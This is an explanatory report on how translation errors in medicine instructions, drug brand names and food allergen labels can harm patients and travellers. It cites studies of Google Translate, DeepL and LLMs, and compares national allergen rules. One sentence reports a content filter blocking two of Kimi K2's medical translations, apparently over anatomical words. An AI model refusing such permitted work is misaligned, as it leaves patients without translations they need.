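Some wrong terms are so absurd that a patient would probably ask about them. When Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2019 and 2020, an Armenian volunteer read that patients could take an "anti-tank missile" for pain, where the English had ibuprofen. In Farsi, "do not blow your nose" became "do not explode your nose".

A Chinese error in the same test was more dangerous because it was more plausible. The English instructions said that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high, and that the patient should take no more until a doctor had reviewed the results. The translation said that the patient's soybean level was too high. A patient who believed this would stop eating soy and keep taking a drug that can cause serious bleeding. One possible cause is that Coumadin belongs to a chemical family called the coumarins, and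 the Chinese word for coumarin contains the character for "bean".

In a similar error in the Seattle trial, the common term "test tube" replaced the rare term "nasogastric tube." "The feeding tube in your child's nose" uses only common words, and if one were mistranslated, the reader could use the others to correct it.

Wu and colleagues' translators repeatedly objected that the tools had translated the name of a medicine, which should have stayed in English so that the patient could find it at an American pharmacy. Keeping the printed name Coumadin would also have let the patient match the warning to the bottle.

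Other English terms left in a translation are usually less helpful. Anyaegbuna and colleagues counted how many of 213 English medical terms four models from 2025 left unchanged in their translations. GPT-5.1 kept 35% of them, and the other three kept between 23% and 27%. The count doesn't distinguish sensible borrowing from failure to translate. In Haitian Creole, however, translations that kept more English terms scored lower on similarity of meaning, so at least some of the borrowing there may be a mistake.

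A term that is correct in one dialect or writing system can also be wrong for a reader who uses another. Volunteers in Taira's study pointed out that Chinese has two writing systems and that Farsi differs between Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan. The one translation flagged in the test of Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the same issue, since Spanish speakers in different countries use different words for concussion. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* suggests including the patient's nationality or dialect in the prompt.

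Even a perfect translation can become unreadable when it is printed. Farsi is written from right to left, but the first Farsi worksheet in Taira's study was printed from left to right. The volunteer couldn't read it, but a doctor who knew no Farsi would have handed it over without noticing the error.

### Omissions

The damage from an omission depends on what is missing. On the severity scale used by Martos and colleagues, where lower scores are worse, a translation that left out the instruction to take rescue medicines received the lowest score. Another translation left out the words "on-call" from an instruction to phone the orthopaedic resident, but it received the highest score because the phone number was still there.

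The rescue medicine line was in plain English, so careless writing doesn't explain why the translation left it out. Numbering the instructions might have exposed the omission, because a doctor who can't read Somali can still see that the English has nine items and the Somali eight. Each instruction needs its own number, though. The faulty translation kept the sentence before the missing one, so if the two had shared a number, the item would have looked complete.

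Numbering wouldn't reveal a single missing word. In Wu's test, the translators considered none of ChatGPT-4's errors harmful, but its Albanian translation of "fetal heart rate" left out "fetal". A pregnant woman could think the result was about her own heart.

Sometimes the whole translation is missing, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. In a study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, a content filter blocked two of Kimi K2's 176 translations, probably because it reacted to anatomical or disease-related words.

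### Numbers, frequency and negation

In 2010, Iman Sharif and Julia Tse published a study of the Spanish medicine labels that pharmacies in the Bronx, New York, printed with translation software. Half of the labels had at least one error, and "once a day" had turned into eleven times a day because *once* is Spanish for eleven, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels* (2010), a summary from the US government's patient safety network.

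Sharif explains in HealthDay's *Prescriptions Translated to Spanish Could Be Hazardous to Health* that the programs printed a mixture of Spanish and English. They left the English word "once" on the label, which a Spanish speaker would naturally read as eleven. At least one patient is known to have taken 11 pills when he was supposed to take his two blood pressure medicines once a day, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010).

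Two other labels in the study had "by the little" instead of "by mouth" and "two kiss" instead of "two times". These look like misspellings, since *boca* (mouth) is one letter away from *poca* (little), and *veces* (times) sounds a bit like *besos* (kisses). Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation* reports that nearly all the pharmacies said a pharmacist checked the labels, but that most of those pharmacists weren't fluent in Spanish.

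The pharmacies could have avoided the worst error by using a digit. "1 time a day" is clumsy English, but if the software fails to translate it, the patient still sees a 1. The software that produced the labels is long out of date, but the same error can still occur wherever a system leaves an English word untranslated and that word means something else in the reader's language.

Lost negation is harder to guard against, because a sentence that loses its "not" is usually still grammatical. Repeating the instruction in positive form helps. For example, "Do not take ibuprofen. Take only paracetamol for pain" contradicts itself if the "not" disappears, and a reader might notice.

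### Brand names that mean a different medicine abroad

A brand name can be dangerous even when the translation copies it correctly. Pharmacy Times' *Travel Alert* (2008) describes an American who took Dilacor XR, a brand of diltiazem, for high blood pressure and ran out while visiting Serbia. In Serbia, Dilacor is a brand of digoxin, a heart drug that requires regular blood tests because too much of it is poisonous. A Serbian pharmacist filled the prescription with digoxin. The patient didn't notice the change and ended up in hospital with life-threatening poisoning after returning to the United States.

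The US drug regulator, the FDA, described this case in a 2006 advisory. It had compared American brand names with those in 28 other industrialised countries and found 18 foreign products with the same name as an American drug but a different active ingredient. Some of the differences are large:

| Brand name | Medicine in the United States | Medicine elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dilacor | Diltiazem, for heart conditions | Digoxin (Serbia), verapamil (Brazil), barnidipine (Argentina) |
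| Flomax | Tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate | Morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory (Italy) |
| Norpramin | Desipramine, for depression | Omeprazole, for ulcers (Spain) |
| Urex | Methenamine, for urinary infections | Furosemide, a water pill (Australia) |

Another 105 American names closely resembled a foreign name for a different drug. EpiPen, which treats severe allergic reactions, resembled Epigen, a Mexican herpes treatment, and Epopen, a Spanish drug for blood loss. The FDA expected both lists to be incomplete. They are now twenty years old, so some of these products will have been discontinued. Drug names approved since then have created new close matches, though reports of actual mix-ups are rare.

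An LLM could make this problem worse than a conventional translation app would. An app just copies the name "Dilacor", but if a traveller in Belgrade asks an assistant what the box is for, the assistant might describe the American drug from memory. It should instead give the active ingredient printed on the box and say that the same brand name may refer to a different drug in the traveller's home country. If the photo doesn't show the ingredient, the assistant shouldn't guess it from the brand.

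Active ingredients can also have two names. Americans call paracetamol "acetaminophen" and adrenaline, the drug in an EpiPen, "epinephrine". A traveller who needs more of a medicine abroad should show the pharmacist the ingredient's local name and the strength. Wu's translators advised keeping the English name, but their patients would be filling prescriptions in the United States. Instructions for a patient about to travel should give both the brand and the ingredient.

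### The Berlin knee implants

Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons at a Berlin hospital fitted 47 consecutive patients with knee implants without bone cement, although the thigh-bone component was designed only for use with cement. The English label on the box read "non-modular cemented", which hospital staff took to mean "non-cemented" (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007, *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants*). The error was partly one of translation, but no translation software was involved.

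Their account relies on German newspaper reports and describes several other failures. The manufacturer sold a cemented and a cementless version of the same implant, and the cemented parts ended up on the shelf for cementless ones. A company representative who attended the operations didn't correct the mistake. One version had a smooth surface and the other a porous one, but neither the surgeons nor the staff handing them the parts noticed. The box also contained a German instruction leaflet.

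The hospital discovered the error about a year after it began using the implant, when the manufacturer added a German sticker meaning "without cement" to the boxes of cementless implants. By the time Fakler and colleagues wrote, 30 patients had had a second operation and four more were waiting for one. The other 13 had reported no complaints.

A label has no grammar to show which word "non-" belongs to, so translation software or someone reading quickly in a second language could attach it to "cemented". "Use with bone cement" would have been much harder to misread. German law required product information in German, but not on the outside of the box. Fakler and colleagues recommend clear labels in the local language on every container and wrapper.

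### Errors that recent systems still make

The most recent detailed evidence comes from text written for doctors. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used the translation service DeepL in January 2026 to translate 310 German radiology reports into English. Eight radiologists then scored and corrected the translations. Of their ratings, 65% were good or excellent and 11% were poor or unusable.

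The serious errors were mostly mistranslated terms. *Mehrsklerosierung*, which means bone looks denser than normal, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the brain and spinal cord. A joint within a toe or finger became the joint at the base of a toe. Changes in the brain's white matter became "medullary" changes, which could suggest a different part of the body.

Seibold and colleagues also counted errors by type in translations of 30 of the reports by several other systems, including commercial and open LLMs. Mistakes in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnosis recurred. The systems less often confused left and right or made errors in negation, uncertainty or follow-up recommendations. The researchers call this count exploratory, and radiology reports contain far more abbreviations than patient leaflets do. Still, German and English both have plenty of training text, so a lack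 of it is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

The types of error in this count are similar to those Wu's translators found in ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate in 2024. Both studies suggest that abbreviations and specialised terms are still a weak point. In Spanish, Claude Sonnet 3.5's near-perfect scores suggest that most of the older errors have become rare, at least with a carefully tested prompt.

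It is much less clear which errors remain for Somali, Armenian and other languages where the worst examples come from older systems. Better translation will not fix the problem of a brand name that means two different drugs, because the translation is already correct in that case.

### Rewriting an instruction before translation

In one medicine list from Khoong's study, the clinician ran three medicines together without punctuation. In Google's Spanish translation, the lidocaine patches were to be "plugged" in for 12 hours and then "turned off". The Chinese translation omitted the word "Valium", leaving an instruction to take 5 mg every 8 hours with no drug named, and changed "inflammation" to "infection".

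The first step is to give each medicine its own numbered line, so that the dose stays with the right name. The second is to write full sentences with a verb, and "hours" instead of "h". The third is to replace words that have several meanings. "On" and "off" can apply to a lamp as well as a patch, so the new version should say "put on your skin" and "remove". The fourth is to give the active ingredient beside the brand name.

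The last step is to ask the doctor, because the original doesn't make clear whether the patient should take Valium on a schedule or only for spasms, how many patches to use, or where to put them. An assistant must not fill these gaps itself. Suppose the doctor answers that the Valium is only for spasms, and that the patient should wear one patch at a time on the lower back. The doctor also agrees to drop "inflammation", since the patient can judge only the pain.

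| Original | Rewritten for translation |
|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen 400 mg every 6 h as needed for inflammation and pain" | 1. Ibuprofen: Take 400 mg if you have pain. Wait at least 6 hours before you take it again. |
| "Valium 5 mg every 8 h for muscle spasms" | 2. Diazepam (Valium): Take 5 mg if you have muscle spasms. Wait at least 8 hours before you take it again. |
| "Lidocaine patches on for 12 h, off for 12 h" | 3. Lidocaine patch: Put 1 patch on the skin of your lower back. Remove it after 12 hours. Wait 12 more hours before you put on a new patch. |

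The new version is about twice as long, but the extra length is justified because most of the added words give information the patient would otherwise have had to guess.

### Evidence that simpler source text reduces errors

In Khoong's study, 11 of 248 Spanish sentences were potentially harmful when the full instructions were above an eighth-grade reading level, compared with 4 of 399 when the instructions were easier. After adjustment, harder instructions had about four times the odds of potential harm (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.5). The gap was smaller in Chinese, at 10% against 7%, and was not statistically significant after adjustment. These results link harder text to harmful errors, but nobody rewrote the hard instructions to see whether the errors went away.

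An earlier study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016), suggested the same thing but tested only six sentences from a leaflet. Google's translation tended to be worse for sentences with a higher reading grade, but with so few sentences none of the correlations was statistically significant. One exception to the trend was "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you", which has a reading grade of only 3.7. All three reviewers found Google's Chinese version of it impossible to understand.

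A reading grade is a poor guide to ambiguity because it depends only on the length of sentences and words. The standard Flesch-Kincaid formula is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. The full sentence about holding the kidney medicine has 15 words and 21 syllables, so its grade is 6.8, and a hospital that accepted anything below eighth grade would have approved it.

The best experimental evidence comes from general text. Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 21 ways of rewriting English before translating it into German, Russian and Chinese. They used small open models and scored the results automatically. Asking a model to simplify the text worked more reliably than asking it to paraphrase the text or make it easier to translate. The gains were small: on a scale where 1 is best, simplification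 raised the average quality score from 0.898 to 0.907 in German, from 0.868 to 0.891 in Russian and from 0.794 to 0.802 in Chinese.

Ki and Carpuat got better results by choosing between the original and simplified versions of each sentence. They translated both, had a model score each translation without a human translation for comparison (a method called quality estimation), and kept the version that scored higher. The simplified version scored higher for 70% to 78% of sentences, and choosing this way raised the averages to 0.922, 0.899 and 0.819.

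A rewrite can become easier to translate by losing some of its meaning. Ki and Carpuat found this trade-off in all three languages, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.66. A lost detail may not matter in a news article, but in a medicine list it could be "at least 6 hours". Human reviewers found that the simplified sentences mostly kept their meaning, which is weak assurance when the text gives a dose.

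When a doctor asks for an outgoing translation, the assistant should show the simplified English and get the doctor's approval before translating, so the doctor can check what the simplification changed or left out. A traveller with a foreign medicine label can't ask the manufacturer to write more clearly, and if the assistant simplifies the label as it translates, she can't tell what it left out. For an incoming translation, the assistant should therefore translate the safety information in full and put any simpler explanation after it.

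## Why a correctly translated allergen label can still mislead

A traveller with a sesame allergy buys seasoned rice crackers in Tokyo, and her phone correctly translates the label, which doesn't mention sesame. In London that would be good evidence that the manufacturer hadn't used any, because UK law requires manufacturers to declare it. Japan only recommends declaring it. According to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *加工食品の食物アレルギー表示ハンドブック* (2026), a Japanese government handbook for food companies, when a label omits a recommended allergen, nobody can tell whether the manufacturer didn't use it or just didn't declare it.

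To draw a conclusion from an allergen label, a traveller has to know which foods the country's allergen labelling law covers. An assistant that only translates the label leaves this out, however accurate the translation is.

### Which allergens manufacturers must declare

An ingredient list doesn't always name every ingredient. Codex Alimentarius' *General Standard for the Labelling of Pre-packaged Foods* (2026), the international model for food labels, lets a manufacturer write "spices" for any mixture of spices that makes up no more than 2% of the food. It also lets the manufacturer leave out what is in a recognised compound ingredient, such as a sauce, if that ingredient makes up less than 5% of the food. Allergen rules require the manufacturer to name certain foods even when they are among the "spices" or in the sauce, but any other food in them can go unnamed.

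Codex is the joint food standards body of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its standard is not binding until a government writes it into law, but many governments use it as a model. A December 2024 revision changed the allergen list. The earlier list, which Hazelton (2023) reproduced in a presentation, included soy and oats, left out sesame, and listed "tree nuts" without naming any. The new list requires sesame and six named tree nuts, and lets each country decide whether to require soy and oats.

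National laws differ from the standard and from each other. UK and EU law both cover 14 allergens, according to Browne Jacobson's *New global standard for 'may contain' allergen labels*. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine for the United States, and FARRP, a food allergy research programme at the University of Nebraska, lists which nuts count. The Canadian entries below draw on *Understanding international provision of allergen information*, a review for the UK's Food Standards Agency, and on the Japanese handbook, which also compares foreign rules.

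| Food | EU and UK | United States | Canada | Japan | Codex standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame | Required | Required | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Mustard | Required | Not covered | Required | Not covered | Each country decides |
| Celery | Required | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Each country decides |
| Buckwheat | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Required | Each country decides |
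| Soy | Required | Required | Required | Recommended | Each country decides |
| Tree nuts | Almond, Brazil nut, cashew, hazelnut, macadamia, pecan, pistachio, walnut | The same eight and pine nut | The same eight and pine nut | Cashew and walnut required; almond, macadamia and pistachio recommended | Almond, cashew, hazelnut, pecan, pistachio, walnut |

The lists differ partly because common allergies differ between countries. Japan bases its list on surveys of its own patients. In the 2023 survey, walnuts caused 15.2% of 6,033 immediate allergic reactions to food, second only to eggs, while hazelnuts caused 0.4%. Mustard allergy seems to vary even within Europe. It ranked fourth among food allergies in a selected group of French patients, but a study of adults in six other European countries found a rate close to zero, according to *Re‐evaluation of behenic acid from mustard seeds*. Regulators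 write these lists for their own populations, so a Japanese label may not protect a visitor with a hazelnut or mustard allergy.

### Recent changes to the lists

In January 2025 the FDA took coconut, chestnut, ginkgo nut, shea nut and several others off its list of tree nuts. Penn State Food Safety (2025) says manufacturers should now leave these out of the "Contains" statement, the line after the ingredients that names the major allergens, even if the food is made with them. Americans with a coconut allergy who used to check that line now have to read the whole ingredient list.

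Japan made cashew labelling compulsory on 1 April 2026 and added pistachio to its list of allergens recommended for labelling. Iwaki City's *カシューナッツが義務表示、ピスタチオが推奨表示に追加されました！* explains that companies can still follow the old rules for packaged food they make or import up to 31 March 2028. Until food labelled under the old rules is off the shelves, a Japanese label that doesn't mention cashew doesn't prove that the food contains none.

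An assistant that answers from memory could easily get these details wrong. Even the Japanese handbook, dated April 2026, still lists coconut and chestnut as allergens in the United States and says soy must be declared under Codex. An assistant should look up the current list for the country where the food was sold and tell the user the list's date.

### What a missing allergen means

If an accurate, fully translated British, French, American or Canadian label doesn't list sesame, the manufacturer didn't deliberately add any. In Japan, the reader also needs to know which allergens the company checked for. The Consumer Affairs Agency encourages companies to print the number near the ingredients, as in 「アレルゲン（29品目対象）」, "Allergens (29 items covered)". The 29 are the nine compulsory allergens and the 20 recommended ones, which include sesame, so the absence of sesame from a label with this note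 means about the same as it would in Britain. If the note covers only the nine compulsory allergens, the food may still contain added sesame.

An assistant summarising a label might mistake the note for boilerplate and drop it. The number also matters, because before April 2026 the full list had 28 items, including cashew but not pistachio, as the comparison in the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *食品表示基準についての改正内容（アレルゲン）について* (2026) shows.

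Mustard and celery are harder to rule out for someone used to European labels. In the EU and UK, manufacturers have to name the mustard in a spice mix, but American and Japanese manufacturers can just list "spices" (香辛料 in Japanese). The "vegetable extract" listed on a packet of instant noodles could also contain celery. If neither word appears on the label, a reader can conclude only that the manufacturer didn't list them separately.

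Japan requires manufacturers to declare buckwheat as an allergen and the EU doesn't, so a Japanese visitor to France with a buckwheat allergy loses a protection she has at home. The label on a French buckwheat pancake mix will normally list buckwheat as an ingredient, but not in the bold type that marks allergens. A small amount in a compound ingredient might not be listed at all.

Japanese law does not require allergen labels on food from restaurants or shop counters, so an unlabelled cake in a Tokyo bakery could contain any allergen. A missing label on a wrapper can mislead people in the same way. The handbook describes a grandmother who knew her grandson was allergic to eggs and gave him an individually wrapped snack. The wrapper listed no allergens, although the outer bag listed egg white. He began coughing and his lips swelled.

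### Reactions to foods outside the European list

Foods that are not on European law's list of mandatory allergens also cause serious reactions. Dolle-Bierke, Gonzalo-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency and Severity of Allergic Reactions to Non-Mandatory Labelled Allergenic Foods*, analysed 589 reactions to ten such foods. The cases came from NORA, a European registry of anaphylaxis (a severe reaction affecting several parts of the body), and EuroPrevall, a study of outpatient clinics.

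Sunflower seed caused 126 of the reactions, more than any other food. In the registry, pine nut accounted for 1.0% of all reactions to food, and pea and buckwheat for 0.7% each. In the clinics, sunflower seed came first at 1.2%, followed by poppy seed and lentil at 0.6% each.

These shares are small, but the reactions were not mild. Dolle-Bierke and colleagues found median severity scores of 4.39 for seeds that manufacturers have to declare and 4.43 for seeds that they don't. The scores for legumes other than peanut were also close, at 4.56 and 4.49. Buckwheat reactions, at 4.77, were less severe than reactions to the cereals that manufacturers must declare, at 6.47.

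The study counted reactions, not labelling failures, and many of the foods may have had no label or one that did list sunflower seeds. The study is still a good reason for an assistant to translate the whole ingredient list and not only the allergens in bold. The registry also recorded 7.4 times as many reactions to fenugreek in 2015–2022 as in 2007–2014. Better reporting could explain some of that rise. Fenugreek is a spice, so a manufacturer could list it as "spices" without naming it.

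### "May contain" and similar warnings

A precautionary allergen statement warns that an allergen may have got into the food by accident, for example from a machine that also handles nuts. The Food Standards Agency's review found that such statements were voluntary in all 18 countries it covered, including the UK, the United States, Canada, Germany and Australia. A label without one may mean that the manufacturer assessed the risk and found it negligible, or that nobody assessed it.

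The presence of a warning isn't very informative either. EU law has no common rules for these warnings, and some companies use them broadly to reduce their legal risk even when contamination is unlikely (Bird & Bird, *EU to harmonise "May Contain" allergen labels*). The European Commission plans to adopt common rules in the last quarter of 2027. In July 2026, Codex adopted guidelines under which companies should warn only if they have assessed the risk scientifically and can't control it through good practice (Henderson, 2026, *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*). Governments still have to put the guidelines into effect.

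Without common rules, the wording is a poor guide to the risk. "May contain nuts" sounds more serious than "may contain traces of nuts", and "produced in a facility that handles nuts" sounds least serious, but three companies with the same level of contamination could each choose a different phrase. Versluis, Knulst and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency, severity and causes of unexpected allergic reactions to food*, warn that confusing wording can lead people with allergies to take risks. An assistant shouldn't add to the confusion by softening "may contain" to "may contain traces of".

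In Australia, companies in a voluntary scheme called VITAL use "May be present" if the likely contamination exceeds a set dose, according to Allergic Living's *FDA Weighs Moving Food Allergen Warnings to Thresholds System*. If an assistant translates this as the usual "may contain" phrase in the reader's language, the reader can't tell that the warning is based on a set dose.

### Japanese warnings that don't look like warnings

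Japan prohibits companies from printing warnings that only say contamination is possible, such as "may contain peanuts," anywhere on the package. If a company can't rule out contamination, the Consumer Affairs Agency encourages it to describe the cause instead, with a statement such as "Products using peanuts are also made on this product's production line."

Japan prohibits "may contain" warnings on food, so "made on the same line" can't be read there as the weaker of two warnings. A British or American traveller may still read it that way and buy the food.

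Some Japanese allergy warnings don't mention contamination. For fish products, the handbook suggests 「本製品で使用している〇〇〇は、えびを食べています。」, which literally means "The [fish] used in this product eats shrimp." This warns people with a shrimp allergy that shrimp from the fish's gut may be in the food, but in translation it can read like a fact about marine life. A similar notice for clams says that small crabs live inside the shells. An assistant should translate the sentence and add its purpose: "This is an allergy warning. The product may contain shrimp."

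If the likely contamination is small and infrequent, a Japanese company doesn't have to warn at all.

### How much allergen a label can leave out

Japanese manufacturers don't have to declare an allergen if the finished food contains less than a few micrograms of its protein per gram. For comparison, VITAL estimates that 0.2 mg of milk protein is enough to cause a reaction in 1% of people with a milk allergy, and 0.1 mg of hazelnut protein in 1% of those with a hazelnut allergy. These figures appear in *Reactivity to allergenic food contaminants* (Fiocchi, Monaci and colleagues, 2023).

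Suppose a food has 2 micrograms of milk protein per gram, which is below the Japanese limit. A 100-gram portion contains 200 micrograms (0.2 mg). About one in a hundred people with a milk allergy could react to that amount, even though the label is legal and correctly translated. The risk is very low for most people with the allergy. But as the allergist Brian Vickery said in a discussion covered by Allergic Living, patients usually won't know whether they are in the small group who would still react.

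There is little evidence on how often this happens. Fiocchi and colleagues describe the frequency and severity of reactions to accidental contamination as unknown. In the preliminary results of *Unexpected allergic reactions to food, a prospective study*, 152 adults with food allergies, followed for an average of 9.7 months, reported 118 unexpected reactions, 52 of them from packaged products. Laboratory analysis of 47 products found the suspected allergen in a third of them. People suspected these products of having made them ill, so the result isn't a contamination rate for ordinary groceries. The study attributed the reactions to both labelling problems and patients' own risk-taking.

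### Words for nuts, wheat and milk

Many languages use the same word for one kind of nut and for nuts in general. French *noix* can mean walnuts or nuts, and it is also part of *noix de cajou* (cashews) and *noix de coco* (coconut). The legal term for tree nuts is often different, such as *fruits à coque* in French or *Schalenfrüchte* in German, which both mean roughly "fruits with shells". Neither term includes peanuts. Spanish *frutos secos* looks like "dried fruits" but usually means nuts, and many people count peanuts among them.

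If it's unclear from the label which meaning is right, an assistant should keep the original word and give both meanings, as in "*noix* (walnuts, or possibly nuts in general)". Choosing "walnuts" because it is the more common meaning could harm someone allergic to hazelnuts.

A literal translation can also name the wrong plant. *Blé noir* is French for buckwheat, but word for word it means "black wheat". Someone with a wheat allergy would avoid the food unnecessarily, while someone with a buckwheat allergy might eat it.

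In Japanese, the character for milk, 乳, is part of 乳化剤, the word for emulsifier. The name comes from how oil and water mix evenly in milk. The handbook tells companies that 乳化剤, 乳酸 (lactic acid) and 乳酸菌 (lactic acid bacteria) don't count as milk declarations. A traveller who searches the label for 乳 will reject many foods unnecessarily and miss some that contain milk, because バター (butter) and チーズ (cheese) are written without the character. An emulsifier may also come from another allergen, which is why companies write 乳化剤（卵由来）, "emulsifier (from egg)".

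乳糖 (lactose) is more dangerous. A shopper in Japan who could eat lactose bought a supermarket bavarois, a set cream dessert, because its label showed 乳糖, and went into anaphylaxis after eating it. The dessert's vegetable fat contained sodium caseinate, which is made from milk protein. Under Japanese rules, a company that has declared an allergen once doesn't have to repeat it for later ingredients, and "lactose" counts as declaring milk. The shopper read the word correctly but didn't know that it meant the dessert contained milk, possibly in more than one ingredient.

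The word "milk" covers different foods in different countries. In Japan, the allergen declaration for milk applies only to cow's milk, while the American one also covers milk from goats and sheep. A Japanese product made with goat's milk therefore doesn't need a milk declaration, although many people with a cow's milk allergy react to goat's milk too.

Two other Japanese phrases need an explanation as well as a translation:

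| On the label | Literal translation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 魚醤（魚介類） | Fish sauce (seafood) | The fish were netted without sorting, so shrimp or crab may be in the sauce |
| 〇〇を使用していない | [Allergen] not used | The company's records show that it didn't add the allergen; accidental contamination is still possible |

A fluent English translation could easily render "peanuts not used" as "peanut-free," which would turn a statement about the recipe into a guarantee that the food contains no peanuts.

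### Losing bold type and "contains" lines

EU law requires manufacturers to make allergens stand out in the ingredient list, and most use bold type. When an assistant returns the list as plain text, the reader can still find "milk", but she can no longer see which words the manufacturer marked as allergens.

The assistant should keep the original's bold type and not add any. If it put "pine nuts" in bold when translating a French label because some people are allergic to them, the reader could assume that the manufacturer had marked every allergen that mattered to her, including sunflower seeds. Japanese companies can choose whether to emphasise allergens, so readers can't infer anything from a lack of bold type on a Japanese label.

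Leaving out a summary line can do more damage. Japanese labels sometimes end with a line listing allergens. In the handbook's sample label for a chocolate cake, the line is （一部に大豆・乳成分・小麦・牛肉・卵を含む）, which lists soy, milk, wheat, beef and egg. Wheat, milk and egg also appear among the ingredients, but soy and beef don't appear anywhere else. An assistant that dropped the line as repetition would leave readers unaware of both, and few people would think to check a chocolate cake for beef.

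The phrase 一部に literally means "in part", so a careless translation might be "partially contains soy", which sounds like a trace. The label means that some of the ingredients contain soy. If additives are listed in a separate box, that box may end with a second allergen line, and a photograph that cuts it off won't show all the allergen information.

### Allergic reactions during travel

*Characteristics of food-related allergic reactions during travel* (Charoensakulchai, Sukme and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 articles and found that between 6.9% and 10.0% of the travellers studied had a reaction during their trip. Peanuts and tree nuts caused up to 75% of reported cases, and most reactions on international trips happened in Europe and in countries where English isn't the main language. The case reports included two deaths. The researchers found little information on risk factors, so the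 review can't show how many of these reactions began with a misunderstood label.

Healio's *Vacations increase risk for food allergy reactions among children* describes a study of 498 Irish children with food allergies. Of the 403 who went on holiday during the year, 33 had an accidental reaction while away. Eighteen of these reactions happened where English wasn't the main language. Reactions on holiday were 2.3 times as likely to be anaphylactic as reactions at other times, and only two of the nine children with anaphylaxis received adrenaline.

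In 15 of the 33 cases, someone had asked about the ingredients or checked them, so checking didn't reliably prevent a reaction. In 14 cases, the family never identified the allergen, and the researchers suggest that unfamiliar local ingredients may have contributed. Twenty reactions involved food from hotels and restaurants, where there is usually no label to translate. A card explaining the allergy would be more useful there.

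Sometimes the label itself is wrong. A Japanese shop advertised "100% rice flour bread", and a customer with a wheat allergy checked that wheat wasn't among the ingredients before eating it. The bread contained wheat gluten, because the maker didn't know that gluten comes from wheat. The customer went into anaphylaxis on the way home.

A label can also mislead because a company mistranslated it. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency lists, among the causes of actual recalls, a translation mistake that left the allergen declaration off an imported product's label. Japan requires importers to translate foreign labels accurately and to find out from the manufacturer whether the food contains any allergen on the Japanese list. An imported package may therefore have two ingredient lists, the original and the importer's. An assistant that can see both should translate both and report every allergen on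 either.

### Working through a Japanese label

The handbook includes a sample label for a chocolate biscuit or similar sweet. The table gives its ingredients in order, with a literal translation:

| On the label | Literal translation |
|---|---|
| 小麦粉、砂糖、全粉乳 | Wheat flour, sugar, whole milk powder |
| カカオマス、植物油脂、ココアバター | Cocoa mass, vegetable oil, cocoa butter |
| ショートニング、加糖練乳 | Shortening, sweetened condensed milk |
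| モルトエキス、食塩 | Malt extract, salt |
| 乳化剤（大豆・卵由来） | Emulsifier (from soy and egg) |
| 香料、膨張剤 | Flavouring, raising agent |

On the package, a slash after the salt separates the ingredients from the additives.

The food contains wheat, milk, soy and egg. According to the handbook, the flavouring in this example also comes from milk, but the company can leave that out because milk is already declared in the listing for milk powder. Someone who checks each ingredient separately for milk would wrongly conclude that the flavouring contains none.

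For other allergens, the conclusion depends on Japanese law as well as on the words:

| Reader's allergy | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| Peanut | The manufacturer has not declared any, and would have had to |
| Cashew | Nothing certain, because the packet may follow the rules from before April 2026 |
| Sesame | Nothing certain, because declaring it is only recommended and there is no note that the label covers 29 allergens |
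| Hazelnut | It isn't a separately listed ingredient, but Japan has no rule that would reveal a small amount inside another one |
| Barley | The food probably contains it, because malt extract is nearly always made from barley |

According to the handbook, manufacturers should check the shortening in chocolate products, because imported shortening sometimes contains peanut oil. If the shortening in this product did, the manufacturer would have to declare peanut unless the amount of protein fell below the Japanese limit. The missing declaration is therefore fairly good evidence that the recipe contains no peanut, but much weaker evidence that the product didn't pick up traces of peanut in the factory.

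Suppose the packet also has a sentence outside the ingredient box: 「本製品の製造ラインでは、落花生（ピーナッツ）を使用した製品も製造しています。」 This is the handbook's suggested notice for plain chocolate made after peanut chocolate on the same line. Manufacturers often clean the line by running more chocolate through it, since water would spoil the product. A little peanut can remain for some time after the switch.

A translation app would show the traveller "Products using peanuts are also made on this product's production line." An assistant can add that peanuts are not a listed ingredient, but that this is an allergy warning. It can also explain that Japanese companies are not allowed to write "may contain peanuts", so she should treat this sentence as meaning the same thing.

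## Reading a label from a photograph, and when to ask for another

A traveller's photo of a crumpled biscuit packet usually isn't as flat, sharp and complete as the sample labels in the Japanese handbook. Before translating the ingredient list, software has to find it, recognise the characters, join the lines in the right order, and separate the languages if there are several. A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the translation, often without any visible sign.

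### From photograph to translated text

Suppose the biscuits were sold in Belgium and list their ingredients in French, Dutch and German. The software first has to separate the lists from the brand name, the nutrition table and the advertising. The traveller will notice if it finds no list, but if it finds the list and misses a separate "may contain" line underneath, the answer will look complete to her. Nagayi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening*, trained a detector to find these panels on South African packaging. The detector found no ingredient list for 54 of 442 products, although trained staff had taken about nine photographs of each.

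The next step turns the image into text. *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026) gives the example of "gelatin" misread as "Gelaton". An app that searches the text for "gelatin" will miss it and give no warning. A person who reads the transcription will probably spot the mistake, but someone who sees only the translation may not, because the translation system may have replaced "Gelaton" with a real word.

The software also lost commas between ingredients, or read them as full stops, in 6 of the 36 photographs Arief tested. This is a nuisance in a list of ingredients, but a lost comma on a medicine label could lead to a tenfold overdose, since much of Europe writes two and a half millilitres as "2,5 ml", which would become "25 ml".

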